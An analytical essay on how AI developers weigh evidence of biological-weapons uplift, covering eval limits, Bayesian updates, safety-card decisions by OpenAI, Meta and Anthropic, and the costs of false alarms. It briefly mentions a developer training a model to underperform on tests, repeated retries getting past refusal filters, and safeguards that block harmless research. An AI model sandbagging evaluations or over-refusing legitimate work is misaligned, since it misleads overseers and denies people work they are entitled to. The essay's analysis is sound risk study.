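SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence from least to most convincing: theoretical arguments, tests of models, trials of real-world uplift, and actual incidents and near misses. Cost is the main reason to use the weaker kinds. A set of test questions costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. SecureBio builds model tests and so has an interest in defending them, but it is frank about their faults.

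The ranking assumes that each kind of study is done well. SecureBio considers a weekend experiment with ten friends in a rented laboratory hardly better than an anecdote. Even an incident might not settle the question, because the first attackers to use AI would probably be people who were already almost capable, and investigators would struggle to prove that the model made the difference. The closest evidence so far is the case covered in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, but Anthropic's disclosure leaves open how much Claude helped.

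A ranking also doesn't tell a company how far to change its mind when two kinds of evidence disagree. Bayes' rule does, given some assumptions. Take an analyst who thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it would double the odds of a novice completing Active Site's core tasks. The model passes a saturated test, which 95% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass. It then shows no significant uplift in a trial as small as Active Site's, which had a 36% chance of detecting such an effect and would report none for 95% of harmless models. The odds that the model is dangerous become

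$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \times \frac{0.64}{0.95} = 0.18$$

which is a probability of 15%.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| It passes the saturated test | 21% |
| It also shows no significant uplift in the small trial | 15% |
| The same, but the trial had a 90% chance of detecting the effect | 3% |

One result is alarming and the other is reassuring, and together they barely change the estimate. Most of the 15% comes from the analyst's starting opinion. A larger trial would have made that opinion matter much less.

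### Cheap tests that predict uplift

Companies can't run a large trial for every model, so SecureBio proposes using a few trials to find cheap tests that predict the results of such trials. It calls these tests "correlates of uplift", after the correlates of protection in vaccine research, which are easily measured signs of immunity that help predict whether a vaccine will work.

Researchers would first record where participants in a trial failed and what the model had told them. They would then find or write test questions about the same difficulties and check whether models that answered these questions better also helped people more in the laboratory. If so, they could estimate each new model's uplift from its answers, without running a new trial.

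Rodriguez and colleagues did part of this when they traced failures in Active Site's trial to wrong advice that newer models often avoid. Nobody has yet shown how many more participants would have succeeded with better advice. A commenter on SecureBio's article said this step takes many assumptions and might yield only case studies, such as one of a mistake that newer models would not have made.

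To properly measure the connection between test scores and uplift, researchers would need uplift figures for several models, preferably from one trial that assigned each participant a single model at random. Participants in Active Site's trial could use several models, so that trial can't provide a separate figure for each. Three models would be too few, because a correlation of 0.9 or stronger would occur by chance 29% of the time.

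Newer models also tend to be better at almost everything. If uplift rises from one generation to the next, it will correlate with scores on nearly any test, even an unrelated one such as a history quiz. Researchers would learn more from models with uneven abilities, such as one that answers virology questions well but interprets laboratory photographs poorly.

A test that predicts uplift at first could later stop predicting it. Once models give good advice about materials, hands-on technique may become the main obstacle, and higher scores on the test would no longer mean more uplift. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test without making it less useful to an attacker. And if the original trial was too small to detect uplift, a test that matched its results would miss it too.

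### Decisions without proof at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI made its first precautionary decision about biology in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability. It did the same for GPT-5 the following month. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy, which defines a High model as one that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI acknowledged that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met this definition.

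The evidence for GPT-5 consisted of question sets, some of them saturated, and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. It didn't include a laboratory trial with novices, but that omission was normal at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven leading companies, Anthropic, and evidently doesn't count OpenAI's older trial of GPT-4. Without a trial for GPT-5, OpenAI decided that a plausible danger was enough to require safeguards. Under its policy, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

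In April 2026, Meta similarly concluded that it was "unable to rule out" that Muse Spark, without safeguards, could materially contribute to the company's chemical and biological threat scenarios (*Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*). The model had scored about as well as rival models on general biology tests, and well above experts on some of them. Meta found these results hard to interpret because nobody knows how high a model must score before it would make a difference to an attacker.

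It therefore commissioned 44 tasks about steps that usually stop attackers. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the available points.

| Tasks passed | Muse Spark | Best model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and operations | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Total | 30 of 44 | 29 of 44 |

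An answer that earns half the points may still contain an error that would ruin the attempt. Meta's rubrics listed such errors, but its experts disagreed about them so much that Meta left the errors out of the results. On the other hand, the models had no internet access or other tools, so an attacker with these might get more out of the models.

Judged by the comparison in the last column, Muse Spark offered attackers almost nothing they couldn't already download. Meta still rated it High, which is consistent with its decision that year to use a world without general-purpose AI as the baseline for judging outcomes. A company that considered only what its own release added could have used the same table to argue for no new safeguards.

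Meta says in its summary that it couldn't rule out the model contributing to the threat scenarios, but in its account of the decision it describes the model as "demonstrating capabilities to substantially contribute" to them. The tests support only the first, weaker claim. The key decision-makers were Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who consulted legal, policy and compliance staff.

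They also had to judge whether safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", the level Meta requires for release. The finished product refused 98% of the prompts in one set of dangerous biology requests. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Meta says it also watches for persistent misuse, but it keeps the details secret so that attackers can't exploit them. Outsiders therefore can't examine the evidence that the safeguards were adequate as closely as the evidence that the model was dangerous.

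### Anthropic's distinction between helping experts and replacing them

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has treated its leading models as having reached CB-1. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, placed the model near but below CB-2. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards and is available only to selected partners.

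Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is consistent with its decision because a model reaches CB-2 only if it can functionally substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model could make an expert team faster and more likely to succeed without being able to replace that specialist.

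The strongest evidence that it could came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant disease specialists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams did better than every specialist team. Graders estimated that work of this quality would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

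Anthropic took the result as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. With three teams on each side, the result may also reflect who happened to take part.

The evidence on the other side came mostly from experts who had worked with the model. They said the model rarely had new ideas, made its designs too complicated, and carried out plans after noticing faults in them. In a separate trial, five teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic gave these weaknesses more weight than the good scores, partly because AI tends to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests. Anthropic had not tested the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know whether they would work. Anthropic's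 Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination after specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment.

The definition of CB-2 had changed shortly before. Anterola and colleagues quote the version in use in April 2026. Under that version, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" actors such as moderately resourced teams, backed by experts, to produce weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. Mythos 5 seems to meet that description. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change as an updated threshold.

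Anthropic had a reason for the change, since it had already written that the old wording, taken literally, covered many existing models and didn't match the risk it was meant to describe. The new standard of replacing an expert is also clearer than the old one of giving significant help. But the change came just before a model that would have been hard to clear under the old wording, and Anthropic both wrote the definition and applied it.

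Anthropic did not rely on the threshold alone. It gave Fable 5 additional filters that block advanced biological research and pass such requests to an older model. It considered the remaining risk low, though higher than for any earlier model. Filters on a public product would not prevent theft, however, and Anthropic admitted that a determined state might have a significant chance of stealing Mythos 5.

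Anthropic also judged the next version, Mythos 5.1, to be below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Checking those weaknesses is better than comparing total scores. Still, comparing each model only with the last lets small increases in risk add up, and Anthropic already considered the threshold close in June.

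An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but criticised how Anthropic had reached that view. Fewer than ten experts may have supplied the most important judgements, and only three assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one design test had two to ten times the model's resources. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check its chemical and biological conclusions before release, though it had done so for some other risks. The reviewers worked from public evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

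### The costs of a missed danger and a false alarm

All three companies added safeguards without proof that they were needed. SecureBio gives the usual justification, which is that wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs far more than wrongly restricting a safe one. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $L$ the expected loss if it is, $r$ the share of that loss that safeguards prevent, and $C$ their cost. Safeguards are worth having if

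$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

In an invented example, a dangerous model adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss is $10 billion. Safeguards that cost $100 million would prevent half of that loss, so they are worth adding if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%. Even the larger trial in the earlier example lowered that probability only to 3%, so the company should add safeguards whatever the trial finds.

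This is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but it depends on how much the safeguards cost. If they cost $1 billion, the minimum probability rises to 20%, and the result of a trial could change the decision. The cost includes the value of research that the safeguards prevent, some of it on vaccines and treatments, so lives may be at stake with or without the safeguards.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the new safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes blocked harmless requests. In August it reduced the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it still barred virology and toxicology work that could also be used for harm.

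False alarms are hard to avoid because malicious users are rare. If ten of a million biology conversations are malicious and a filter blocks 5% of the harmless ones, it stops about 50,000 legitimate conversations. Cutting that by 85% leaves 7,500, or 750 for every malicious conversation. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations whose research the filters impede can apply to Anthropic for verification. This reduces the disruption for those that qualify, but it also gives attackers a reason to pose as legitimate researchers.

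Precaution also makes thresholds less informative. If companies treat every strong model as having reached the lower threshold, that classification can't be used to tell which models are more dangerous. Safeguards haven't consistently followed the upper threshold, CB-2, either. Anthropic judged both Opus 5 and Fable 5 to be below CB-2, but gave Opus 5 looser biology filters even though it did marginally better on virology. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, asks why Fable 5 needs stricter filters if Opus 5 doesn't. Anthropic's answer was that Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and makes its designs too complicated. But Anthropic later gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5, again without finding that the model had reached CB-2.

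Anterola and colleagues propose a common numerical threshold for this kind of judgement. Experts would estimate a model's uplift at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their ranges, as in SaferAI's cyber models. Companies would have to act if the combined estimate gave at least a 10% chance that the model more than doubles success (a 90th-percentile uplift ratio above 2) and the uplift came from the stages that currently stop attackers. Greater uncertainty would make the rule easier to trigger, so a company could avoid restrictions by producing better evidence.

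Active Site's results show how cautious the rule is. If the uncertainty around the estimated ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90th percentile is just under 2. The trial was widely reported as finding no uplift, yet it would have come very close to triggering the rule if it had covered the whole chain. Anterola and colleagues accept that nobody has yet produced the estimates their threshold requires for each stage.

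### What the EU code of practice asks for

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most capable models, covers both the pathway and the tests. Signatories agree to develop scenarios for each serious risk, build risk models from them, and estimate the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words.

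Under the code, evaluations should also be reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the result reflects what the testers set out to measure and not a flaw in the test. Elicitation should match what realistic attackers could achieve and, with some exceptions, independent evaluators should take part.

These requirements address several weaknesses in the decisions above, especially the lack of outside checks. But a company can still describe a risk as "low" without giving a number, and researchers cannot check the external validity of any test of a biological attack against real attacks. Anterola and colleagues report that a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on better methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the AI Act, and that SaferAI is responsible for the risk modelling.
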